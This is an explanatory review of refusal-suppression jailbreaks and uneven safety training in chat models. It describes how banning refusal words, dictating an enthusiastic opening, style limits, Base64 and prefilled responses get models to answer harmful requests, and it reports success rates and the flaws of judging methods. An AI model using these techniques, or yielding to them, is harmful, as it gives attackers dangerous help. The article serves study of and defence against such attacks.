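# Refusal-suppression attacks on aligned language models and uneven safety training across tasks

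## How chat models are trained to refuse, and two ways that training fails

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users' messages. Safety training is the part of that process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or limit its help with them, and a refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. People have been bypassing refusals since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Two closely related methods exploit how models learn to refuse. One is to forbid the model to use its usual refusal phrases, and the other is to give it a harmful text along with a routine task, such as summarizing the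 text.

### Three stages of training

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to better predict the next token. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. If the training text contains harmful material, the model learns to produce that too. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue formally in *Mission Impossible* that a model that imitates such text well can also output harmful content when a user asks for it directly.

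Instruction tuning then trains this text-continuing model to do what a user asks, using instructions for a wide range of tasks, each paired with a good answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 45.6% of the requests in one InstructGPT dataset asked for new text, 12.4% were open questions, 6.6% asked for a rewrite and 4.2% for a summary. Smaller shares asked the model to classify texts or extract facts from them. Public collections such as FLAN recast dozens of older language-processing exercises, including translation and summarization, as instructions.

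For safety training, developers collect harmful requests, often from testers whose job is to provoke bad answers, and train the model to refuse them. The tasks in this data vary much less. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main public safety-training datasets in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* and noted that all of them came from chat or question-and-answer settings. A typical item is a short question with no document attached.

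In practice the second and third stages run together. Most commercial developers keep their data private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family released with the data for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The smaller of the two reasoning models then learned to imitate 2.27 million sample answers, of which about 90,000 (4%) concerned safety. The next step used 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and about 11,900 of them (6%) concerned safety. The final step used about 105,000 prompts in instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category. Refusals can be strong even when safety examples are a small share of the data. The larger reasoning model's score on a set of safety tests rose from 65.3 to 68.8 over the final step, and reached 83.6 when the developers ran that step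 for longer. For these attacks, the range of inputs that the safety examples cover matters more than the number of examples.

Developers also have to decide which goal takes priority when two conflict. InstructGPT's trainers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked the people evaluating the finished model to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. They left for later work the harder design question of when a model should decline a request.

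### The training objective and the pull it leaves

Much instruction tuning and safety training has relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and gives each answer a score. The chat model then generates answers of its own, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so as to raise the score. The usual objective is

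$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, and *y* is a response. The model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, has weights θ and gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of that model from before this step. The reward model supplies the score *r*(*x*, *y*), and 𝔼 denotes an average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two agree. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

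The penalty has a good purpose. Reward models are imperfect, and a chat model that chases the score without restraint drifts into odd text that happens to score well, or into declining everything. But the penalty also has a lasting effect on the finished model, which is easiest to see from the exact solution of the objective, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;=\;\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

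The factor *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best possible model under this objective is the old model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two responses earn the same reward, the one that was more likely under the old model remains more likely.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on refusal. Suppose only two responses are possible, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the reward model scores the refusal 5β higher. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. If the harmful answer is ten times as likely as the refusal under the reference model, the trained model refuses about 94% of the time. If the user adds wording that would make a refusal very strange English, so that the harmful answer is ten thousand times as likely under the reference model, the trained model refuses about 1.5% of the time with the same reward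 and β. The same arithmetic applies partway through a response. Texts in the pretraining data that open with cheerful agreement rarely go on to decline, and the penalty keeps the trained model close to that pattern. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so the formula describes a tendency and does not predict refusal rates.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that safety training includes a trade-off between safety and fluent continuation, which larger models or more data do not remove. They point to InstructGPT's objective, which contained the KL penalty and, in its main version, a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Su and colleagues go further and call the penalty "exactly the problem", because any harmful answer that the reference model could give stays possible after training, however improbable. To reduce the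 problem, they changed how the reference probabilities were computed, but only for harmful prompts. They added a reminder about ethical standards to the start of each one, so that the reference probabilities favoured safe answers. Averaged over a range of attacks on one open model, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response judged harmful) fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These results support their diagnosis, though most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

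Many recent training recipes leave the penalty out. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 and described this as common practice. There are two reasons to think the argument still applies, though the pull toward the original model may be weaker without an explicit penalty. First, Olmo 3's preceding step used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model and has the reference model built into its formula. Second, reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point anyway. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that when a model learns from its own outputs, it settles on solutions close to the original, even though many others would also earn the reward.

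The first few tokens of a reply strongly influence whether a chat model refuses. *Steering Externalities* (2026) altered the internal activations of open chat models for benign purposes, such as making them more compliant or having them write in a structured data format. The resulting changes in token probabilities peaked at the start of the response and then levelled off. The paper interprets this as a shift in probability from refusal openings to other openings, from which the model then continued.

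### Jailbreaks and the attacker's access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who starts from a prompt *P* that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt *P′*. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to *P*. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model stops refusing when the prompt's surface form changes but its harmful intent does not.

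Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which says what to do with it. A jailbreak changes only the query. This division fits both of the attacks described at the outset. In the first, the instruction not to refuse is a new query attached to the same harmful request. In the second, the user pastes in a harmful document, which is the concept, and the query is "summarize this" or "translate this." The division fits the second attack less well because the user already has the harmful text and a summary may add little to it, so it is less obvious that the model should refuse.

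An attacker's options depend on access, and most of the research uses one of two threat models. In the first, the attacker has only the chat window. Wei and colleagues assumed such an attacker, who could send messages, read the replies and try again, but could not see the weights, rewrite the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or alter the record of the conversation. Both attacks are possible within these limits and need no technical skill.

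In the second threat model, the attacker has the model's weights, which anyone can get if the developer has released them for download. The attacker can then calculate how each change to the input would shift the probability of a refusal, and use a program to search for text that lowers it. The attacker can also edit the model itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats these two abilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about how it works. It lists the ability to change the weights under a separate heading, "model control". Some services fall between the two threat models because they let users see token probabilities or adjust how the model picks its words. Withholding the weights does not fully protect a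 model, because attackers can develop an input on an open model and try it on a closed one.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks succeed through two failures of safety training, the first of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes those goals conflict. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) offers an example unrelated to safety. The researchers told the chat model Llama 2 to answer truthfully but never say a certain word, then asked it to complete a sentence about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. No response can fully satisfy both demands if the forbidden word is "California", whereas forbidding "Florida" creates no conflict. A jailbreak of this type has the same structure, with refusal as one of the demands.

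The second failure is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Suppose a developer trains a model not to give away the endings of detective novels, using only plain English questions as examples. If a user asks in Morse code, the model may well give away the ending, because it learned to read Morse code from web text but none of its safety examples showed a refusal of a Morse code request.

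A test by Wei and colleagues shows that the attack's success depends on the model's ability. They put 32 harmful requests into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave on-topic answers to 34% of the encoded requests, against 3% of the same requests in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the encoded requests. Its output was unclear in 91% of cases, largely because it could not follow the encoding. Both models date from 2023, and the researchers could not inspect their training data, so the explanation rests on the models' behaviour alone.

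An instruction that forbids refusal is mainly a case of competing objectives. Following the instruction makes the model less likely to begin with the words that usually open a refusal, and once the reply has started another way, the model continues from there. Both NIST and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) classify refusal suppression this way. A request to perform a routine task on a harmful document is mainly a case of mismatched generalization. NIST's examples of that failure all involve disguise, such as ciphers, misspellings and rare languages, whereas here both the document and the task are in plain language. The combination of the two still qualifies because, as Fu and colleagues explain, instruction tuning covers summarizing and translating at length while safety training concentrates on short questions, so the model has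 had much practice at performing the task and little at declining it.

The two failures call for different fixes. Gaps in coverage call for safety examples on more kinds of input, while a conflict between goals calls for a change in the objective or in how the model ranks its instructions. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to build values in from pretraining onwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has since tested this idea with some success, though on questions about an AI's loyalties and not on refusal. The distinction is also used in evaluation, and *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports separate scores for a model's resistance to the two kinds of attack.

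Most real attacks involve both failures. The instruction "Summarize this" competes with refusing, but the text to be summarized may also be unlike anything in the safety data. Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap they found between tasks, a trade-off between usefulness and safety and a shortage of safety data resembling long documents, though they acknowledge that they could not measure the trade-off directly. Rules about forbidden words rarely accompany a question, so a model whose safety training contained nothing like them also has a coverage problem. Developers can reduce that problem by training on known jailbreaks, and Olmo 3's safety data include about 41,000 examples from the WildJailbreak collection. New combinations are harder to anticipate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model withstands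 one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less similar to anything in the safety data.

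## How an instruction that forbids refusal changes the answer

In its simplest form, refusal suppression is a few lines of plain English that a user adds to a harmful request. Later studies often reuse the version that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023. It forbids apologies, disclaimers and negative remarks about the subject, and it lists words the answer must not contain, several of them common in refusals. These rules are not harmful in themselves, and a shop could set much the same ones for its product descriptions.

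### From the instruction to the answer

Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow rules about the form of an answer, such as a word limit. A ban on apologies looks like another such rule, and Wei and colleagues note that developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions. Following the ban makes the usual refusal openings less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other openings become more likely, including those that begin an answer. Once the model has written such an opening, it is more likely to finish the answer because that continues the text fluently.

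An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that refusal openings together hold a share *p* = 92% of the probability and answer openings hold the other 8%. The odds of refusal are then 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. Suppose also that the instruction lowers the log-odds of refusal (the natural logarithm of those odds) by *s* = 3, giving a new share *p′*:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}\;=\;\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\;-\;s$$

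Subtracting 3 from the log-odds divides the odds by *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, which leaves 0.57 to 1. The chance that the response opens with a refusal falls to about 36%, and the chance that it opens with an answer rises from 8% to about 64%.

The same instruction has much less effect when the model is more certain to refuse. If refusal openings had 99.9% of the probability, the same shift of 3 would raise the chance of an answer opening from 0.1% to only about 2%. A developer can therefore weaken the attack by making refusal more certain, without teaching the model anything about forbidden words.

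A model that starts to answer may still refuse partway through. If one in ten of the answers turned into a refusal this way, the 64% in the example would fall to about 57%. The instruction probably helps prevent these later refusals too, because it bans some words that typically introduce a change of direction, and it bans disclaimers, where the model might also begin to refuse.

The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, a 64% chance means about two attempts in three begin with an answer. Wei and colleagues instead had the models take the most likely token every time. A small shift in probability can then turn a consistent refusal into a consistent answer, or leave the output unchanged if the most likely token stays the same.

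Rules about the form of an answer also reduce refusals when the task is harmless. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts that insisted on an answer with prompts that left the model freer in how to respond, and open models tended to refuse more often with the freer prompts. With the least restrictive wording, five of the open models refused between 40% and 74% of the time on a task about offensive language. The wording made almost no difference on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the models were less likely to refuse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern supports the first step of the explanation, because demanding an answer reduced refusals even though no request was harmful.

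### The 2023 test

Wei and colleagues tested the instruction on the same 32 harmful prompts they used for Base64. They took 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted 16 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke bad answers. The prompts were a demanding test because developers had used such examples in safety training. The researchers labelled every response by hand. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful, on-topic answer.

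| Change to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Inverted rules (apologies and disclaimers welcome) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dictated enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Dictated neutral greeting | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Limits on vocabulary and punctuation | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Answer in a structured data format | 34% | 9% | 28% |
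| Refusal suppression, dictated opening and Base64 | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same, with style limits | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same, with a request for website content | 94% | 81% | 3% |

The instruction alone worked on a minority of prompts, but far more often than the unmodified requests did. All three models still answered a harmless control question correctly with the rules in place, so the rules had not simply confused them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as vulnerable as the more capable GPT-4, because refusal suppression only requires a model to understand plain English rules. The two models differed more on Base64 attacks, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64.

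The test used only 32 prompts, so its margin of error is wide. GPT-4's 25% is eight prompts and Claude's 16% is five. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 13% to 42% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 32% for Claude, so the test cannot show that either model was more vulnerable. Even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. These intervals are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, but the researchers chose them to cover many kinds of harm.

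The comparison with the inverted rules is firmer because it used the same prompts for both versions. The inverted rules never succeeded, so wherever the results differed, only refusal suppression had worked. This happened on eight prompts for GPT-4 and five for Claude. If the wording made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time for GPT-4 and 6% for Claude. This is good evidence that the wording matters for GPT-4, but only suggestive evidence for Claude.

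GPT-4 still refused 72% of the prompts when the instruction forbade refusal. In one published example, it refused without breaking the rules by replacing the stock phrase "As an AI language model", which contains a banned word, with "Being an AI language model". A model with a strong enough tendency to refuse can do so in words that the list doesn't forbid.

### Dictated openings, style rules and combinations

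A user can also tell the model how to begin its answer. Refusal suppression makes many openings less likely but leaves others available, whereas a dictated opening specifies exactly one. Wei and colleagues dictated an enthusiastic sentence that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary text, and the attack succeeded on 22% of prompts with GPT-4. A neutral greeting succeeded on 6%, which suggests that the content of the opening matters, not just the fact that the user dictated it. However, the prompt set was small, and the difference is between seven successful prompts and two.

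Neither opening worked on Claude v1.3, nor did any role-play attack in the study. The researchers saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but any such training had not removed its weakness to refusal suppression.

Style rules that limit vocabulary and punctuation succeeded on 22% of prompts with GPT-4, close to the result for refusal suppression, and on 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though they do not mention refusal. Wei and colleagues explain that these models wrote their refusals in a polished, professional style, so rules that prevent that style also make the usual refusals unlikely.

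The combinations did much better than any of their parts. On the original 32 prompts, the strongest combination for GPT-4 succeeded 94% of the time. It succeeded 81% of the time on Claude, where a slightly simpler combination did marginally better. The researchers then tried the strongest combination on 317 prompts they had not seen while designing the attacks. It succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 (plus or minus about three percentage points) and 87% with Claude (plus or minus about four). These figures are much more precise than the earlier ones, and they show that the attack was not tailored to the original set.

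How much refusal suppression contributed to those totals is unknown, because all three combinations included it. They also all included Base64, which alone succeeded on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Testing the same combinations without refusal suppression would have shown how much it added. Base64 also explains why the combinations did so poorly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where nearly all the responses to them were unclear.

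### What the inverted rules prove

The inverted rules kept the attack's layout and the harmful request but invited the model to apologize and add disclaimers. They never succeeded, so the attack must depend on what the rules say, not only on surrounding a request with extra text or numbered rules.

The researchers inverted all the rules together in the control, so it does not show which rule is responsible. The word list might cause most of the effect, or the ban on negative remarks about the subject might, since a refusal usually has to include something negative about the request.

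The inverted rules are also not a neutral comparison, because inviting the model to apologize may encourage refusal. With success rates of 0% to 3% on unmodified prompts, there was almost no room to observe such an effect. Besides reversing the rules' direction, the inversion made them less strict by replacing prohibitions with suggestions that the model could ignore. Perhaps any demanding set of rules makes a model more likely to comply, whatever the rules concern. The success of the style rules is consistent with this. A better test would strictly ban words that have nothing to do with refusal or with the usual style of refusals.

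Finally, the control shows that the wording changes the outcome, but not that it does so through the first few tokens. A ban on disclaimers might also signal what kind of user is asking or what kind of answer they want. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the probabilities inside GPT-4 or Claude, and they presented their account as a hypothesis. The evidence about opening tokens comes mainly from later work on open models.

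### How much depends on the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained and safety-trained versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and Gemma. They found that safety training changed the models' behaviour mostly over the first few tokens of a response. If an attack gets the model past those tokens, the rest of the response has much less protection. The researchers add that safety can also be deep or shallow in ways other than the number of tokens it affects.

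The later tokens have some protection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses. Averaged over three models, the suppression score between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a method that introduced its training examples in stages. How much the protection is concentrated at the start therefore depends on the training method.

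Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, repeated the token-by-token comparison on harmless data and again found the largest differences near the start. This suggests that chat training in general, not just safety training, works largely by changing how responses begin. Refusal is more vulnerable than most behaviours because its openings are uniform. Guo and colleagues report that refusals consistently began with one of a small set of phrases, and they needed only 23 to represent them.

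They then tested how much refusal depends on those phrases by retraining models on harmless questions in a way that broke the link between a refusal phrase and the refusal that usually follows it. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, the share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94% to 34%. Retraining on the same harmless material without refusal phrases lowered it only to 88%, and random phrases had no comparable effect. The altered models often wrote a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, because the phrase protects the user only if the model has learned to continue it with a refusal.

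This experiment required changing the weights. When Guo and colleagues instead put up to ten examples of the altered pattern in the prompt, safety did not decline, so the link between the phrase and refusal seems hard to undo from the prompt. Refusal suppression leaves that link intact and is meant to keep the model from writing the phrase.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared asking a model to start its response differently with writing the start for it. They had a language model write a short passage imitating the beginning of a helpful train of thought, then placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the tested model's response, where some programming interfaces let users write. Averaged over 32 open models, the passage raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points in the user's message and by 35 to 41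 points in the response. The text was the same in both places, so its position caused the difference. A model given a rule in the prompt still generates its own opening, and the models usually generated a safe one.

Commercial models from late 2025 varied widely in how much a user-written opening to the response weakened their safety training. On AdvBench, such openings raised the attack success rate on Google's two Gemini 3 models from below 2% to above 75%. The rate stayed at 0.2% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude result is particularly informative because Anthropic's interface supported user-written openings, whereas Li and colleagues had to adapt the method for OpenAI's. Models commonly depend heavily on the first words of a response, but developers can evidently prevent this.

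Refusals have also changed in tone since 2023. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of the refusals it examined were explicit, that about half of the models apologized little or not at all, and that none hedged. A rule against apologies therefore probably prevents fewer refusals than it did when "I'm sorry" was the standard opening, but a rule against saying directly that the model can't or won't help still applies to most refusals.

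### Measurements since 2025

Guo and colleagues also tested a shortened version of the 2023 instruction by itself on 13 open models, without retraining them. They used AdvBench, HEx-PHI (330 harmful instructions in 11 categories) and Sorry-Bench (440 in 44 categories). The table gives the percentage of responses that an automated judge rated safe, without and with the instruction. The averages cover all 13 models, and the other rows show only some of them.

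| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 96 → 86 | 91 → 81 | 77 → 49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96 → 79 | 92 → 78 | 93 → 34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 → 92 | 100 → 87 | 87 → 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 89 → 86 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 100 → 96 | 92 → 85 | 90 → 56 |
| GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model | 100 → 98 | 99 → 91 | 85 → 55 |

The instruction lowered the models' rate of safe responses by an average of about ten percentage points on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and by 28 points on Sorry-Bench. The Sorry-Bench rate fell for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which had responded safely to only 23% of the requests without the instruction.

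The earlier arithmetic predicts part of the difference between the collections. The models were less likely to respond safely on Sorry-Bench even without the attack, and the same push takes more percentage points off a less certain refusal. On the log-odds scale, the average fell by about 1.25 on both AdvBench and Sorry-Bench, although the drop in percentage points was three times as large on Sorry-Bench. The fall on HEx-PHI was smaller, at about 0.8. These figures are rough because an average over many models and prompts does not behave exactly like a single probability. Sorry-Bench also used a different judge from the other two collections, which may account for some of the gap.

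Refusal suppression was the most effective overall of the five manual attack prompts in the study. A prompt that dictated how the answer should begin, in the style used in 2023, lowered the average Sorry-Bench score only from 77% to 73%, and it raised the score on several models. The two methods had performed almost equally on GPT-4 in 2023. A plausible reason for the difference is that a flippant scripted opening is easy to recognize as an attack, while rules about wording resemble ordinary instructions.

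Li and colleagues likewise place refusal suppression among the most effective of the 56 techniques they compared on eight recent open models. But a technique can rank high without succeeding often. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested it with two related prompts on models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that such prompts generally had limited effect unless someone had first fine-tuned the model to respond to them. Their score also reflected how useful an answer was, so a vague answer counted for less than it would in a simple tally of refusals.

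### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its visible answer, so it can consider whether to refuse before it reaches the words that a ban on refusal phrases is meant to control. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether four open models do this. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed more closely than answers from different chains. With GPT-oss-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses, and the decision is not always made before the reasoning starts.

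The researchers next took 32 prompts for which the chain of thought clearly decided the outcome, and regenerated the reasoning from successive points to find when the decision was settled. In a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, the first few sentences usually settled it. For one harmful request, an opening sentence that treated the task as the model's own problem led to almost full compliance across 15 runs. A nearly identical sentence that presented the task as someone else's request led to refusal in all 15. The outcome now depended on the first words of the chain of thought instead of the first words of the answer. In GPT-oss-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the decision formed more gradually.

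The results of Guo and colleagues only partly support the expectation that refusal suppression is weak against reasoning models because its rules concern the wording of the answer. On AdvBench their two reasoning models lost 4 points and 1 point, while the other 11 models lost 11 on average, though some of those, such as Gemma-2-9B, also lost very little. On Sorry-Bench the two reasoning models lost 34 and 30 points, slightly more than the average of 28 for the others. The rules may have influenced the reasoning itself, or the reasoning may have concluded that the less clear-cut requests were acceptable. The scores for the final responses are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

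In tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning also had mixed effects on jailbreak prompts. On Sorry-Bench with its collection of jailbreaks, turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate of Qwen3-32B from 7% to 22%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5-Air from 15% to 12%. Part of Qwen's increase came from the scoring, which counted a response as unsafe if the chain of thought contained harmful material, even when the final answer was a refusal. Based on final answers alone, Qwen's rate with reasoning on was still 13%.

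The two strongest combinations from 2023, which joined refusal suppression with Base64, a dictated opening and style rules, still roughly quadrupled the attack success rate on GPT-oss-20B with reasoning on. Li and colleagues ranked that model the safest of the 32 they tested.

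## Telling a harmful answer from a missing refusal

Every success rate depends on a judge, meaning the person, word list or model used to classify responses as refusals or harmful answers. Refusal suppression makes this classification unusually hard. The simplest judges search for stock refusal phrases, which the attack tells the model not to write. If the model declines in other words, changes the subject or produces nonsense, such a judge records a success. A search for the usual wording would have missed the refusal beginning "Being an AI language model" that GPT-4 gave.

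The opposite error occurs when a harmful answer includes an apology or a warning, and the judge counts it as a refusal because it contains a listed phrase. Refusal suppression makes this error rarer by banning apologies and disclaimers. Both effects raise the measured success rate even if the model gives no more harmful help than before. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 requests both with and without the attack. If 98 of the ordinary refusals contain a listed phrase but only 70 of the refusals under attack do, the reported success rate rises from 2% to 30%.

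### What the two rates count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response judged harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula for *n* requests with up to *K* attempts at each:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one attempt}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

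Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a request, *y<sub>it</sub>* is the response on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of requests with at least one successful response, so it grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. The rate doesn't measure how useful or dangerous the answers are unless the judge takes that into account.

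The task process rate is the share of harmful documents on which a model does the requested task instead of refusing. Fu and colleagues estimated it as the share of outputs that contained none of a short list of English refusal phrases. An output without those phrases may still not complete the task, but their manual checks suggested that the models generally did. The rate treats all tasks alike, even though a translation reproduces a harmful document in full and a sentiment label reveals almost nothing. Fu and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of the outputs as a rough measure of how effectively the models had done each task.

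Searching for refusal phrases can be more accurate for some tasks than others. If a model asked to translate a document into Chinese refuses in Chinese, the search misses the refusal and counts the document as processed. If a model corrects the capitalization of a document that contains "I cannot", the phrase stays in the output and the search counts it as a refusal. The first error would inflate the measured rate of translation, so it can't explain why the models in this study translated documents less often than they performed other tasks.

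### Searching for refusal phrases

*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways phrase matching fails. The search often covers only the start of a response, and if it stops after 32 tokens it can miss a later refusal. A search of the first 512 tokens can count harmful instructions as a refusal because they end with a warning. Phrase matching can also count a response as harmful when it agrees to help but then drifts to another topic, or when it just repeats the request repeatedly. Other responses are harmful but can be counted as refusals because they repeat a word from the request, such as "illegally", that is also on the refusal list.

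Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% when a language model scored the usefulness of the answers, the lowest of the eight. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. They had not checked the usefulness judge against human labels, so 2.7% may be inexact too, but phrase matching was plainly wrong about most of those 50 responses.

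Researchers still use phrase lists because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses and also reported a language model's verdicts. The paper acknowledges that the list can miss unusual refusals and misjudge responses that contain a refusal phrase but still comply.

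### Judging the content of the answer

Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into three classes. They first checked whether a response refused to engage with the harmful content. If it did not, they counted it as a success if it was both harmful and on topic, and labelled it "unclear" otherwise. In the Base64 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, most responses were "unclear", and a search for refusal phrases would have counted each of these as a success unless it contained a listed phrase. The researchers did not label answers for quality or accuracy, but they remarked that successful answers often looked informative.

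Quality is the focus of StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a scoring method, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With *r* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with *s* and *c* as the two ratings, the score is

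$$\text{score}\;=\;(1-r)\,\times\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but is entirely vague and unconvincing. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625.

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and treated the median rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the success of attacks by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. They also ranked 17 attacks by how well each worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT (1 would mean the same order) and −0.39 for phrase matching. With so few attacks, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but phrase matching clearly did not identify the better attacks.

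According to Souly and colleagues, the gap arises because attacks that make a model more willing to answer also make it less able to answer well. They tested 37 attacks on a model without safety training, which had no reluctance to overcome, and also added the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that had prevented the most refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the answers. However, the researchers counted those refusals by phrase matching, so an attack that produces garbled text would appear to prevent refusals while also lowering quality. This may account for part of the trade-off.

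Murphy and colleagues used StrongREJECT scores in their study of fine-tuning, in which some prompts asked for answers in a cipher. If a model agrees to such a request but garbles the cipher, phrase matching records a success and StrongREJECT gives a score near zero. The StrongREJECT score is right for estimating how much help an attacker gets, but it is less informative about safety training, because a low score can mean either that the model refused or that it tried and failed. Researchers need a separate refusal rate to tell the two apart.

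### How accurate automated judges are

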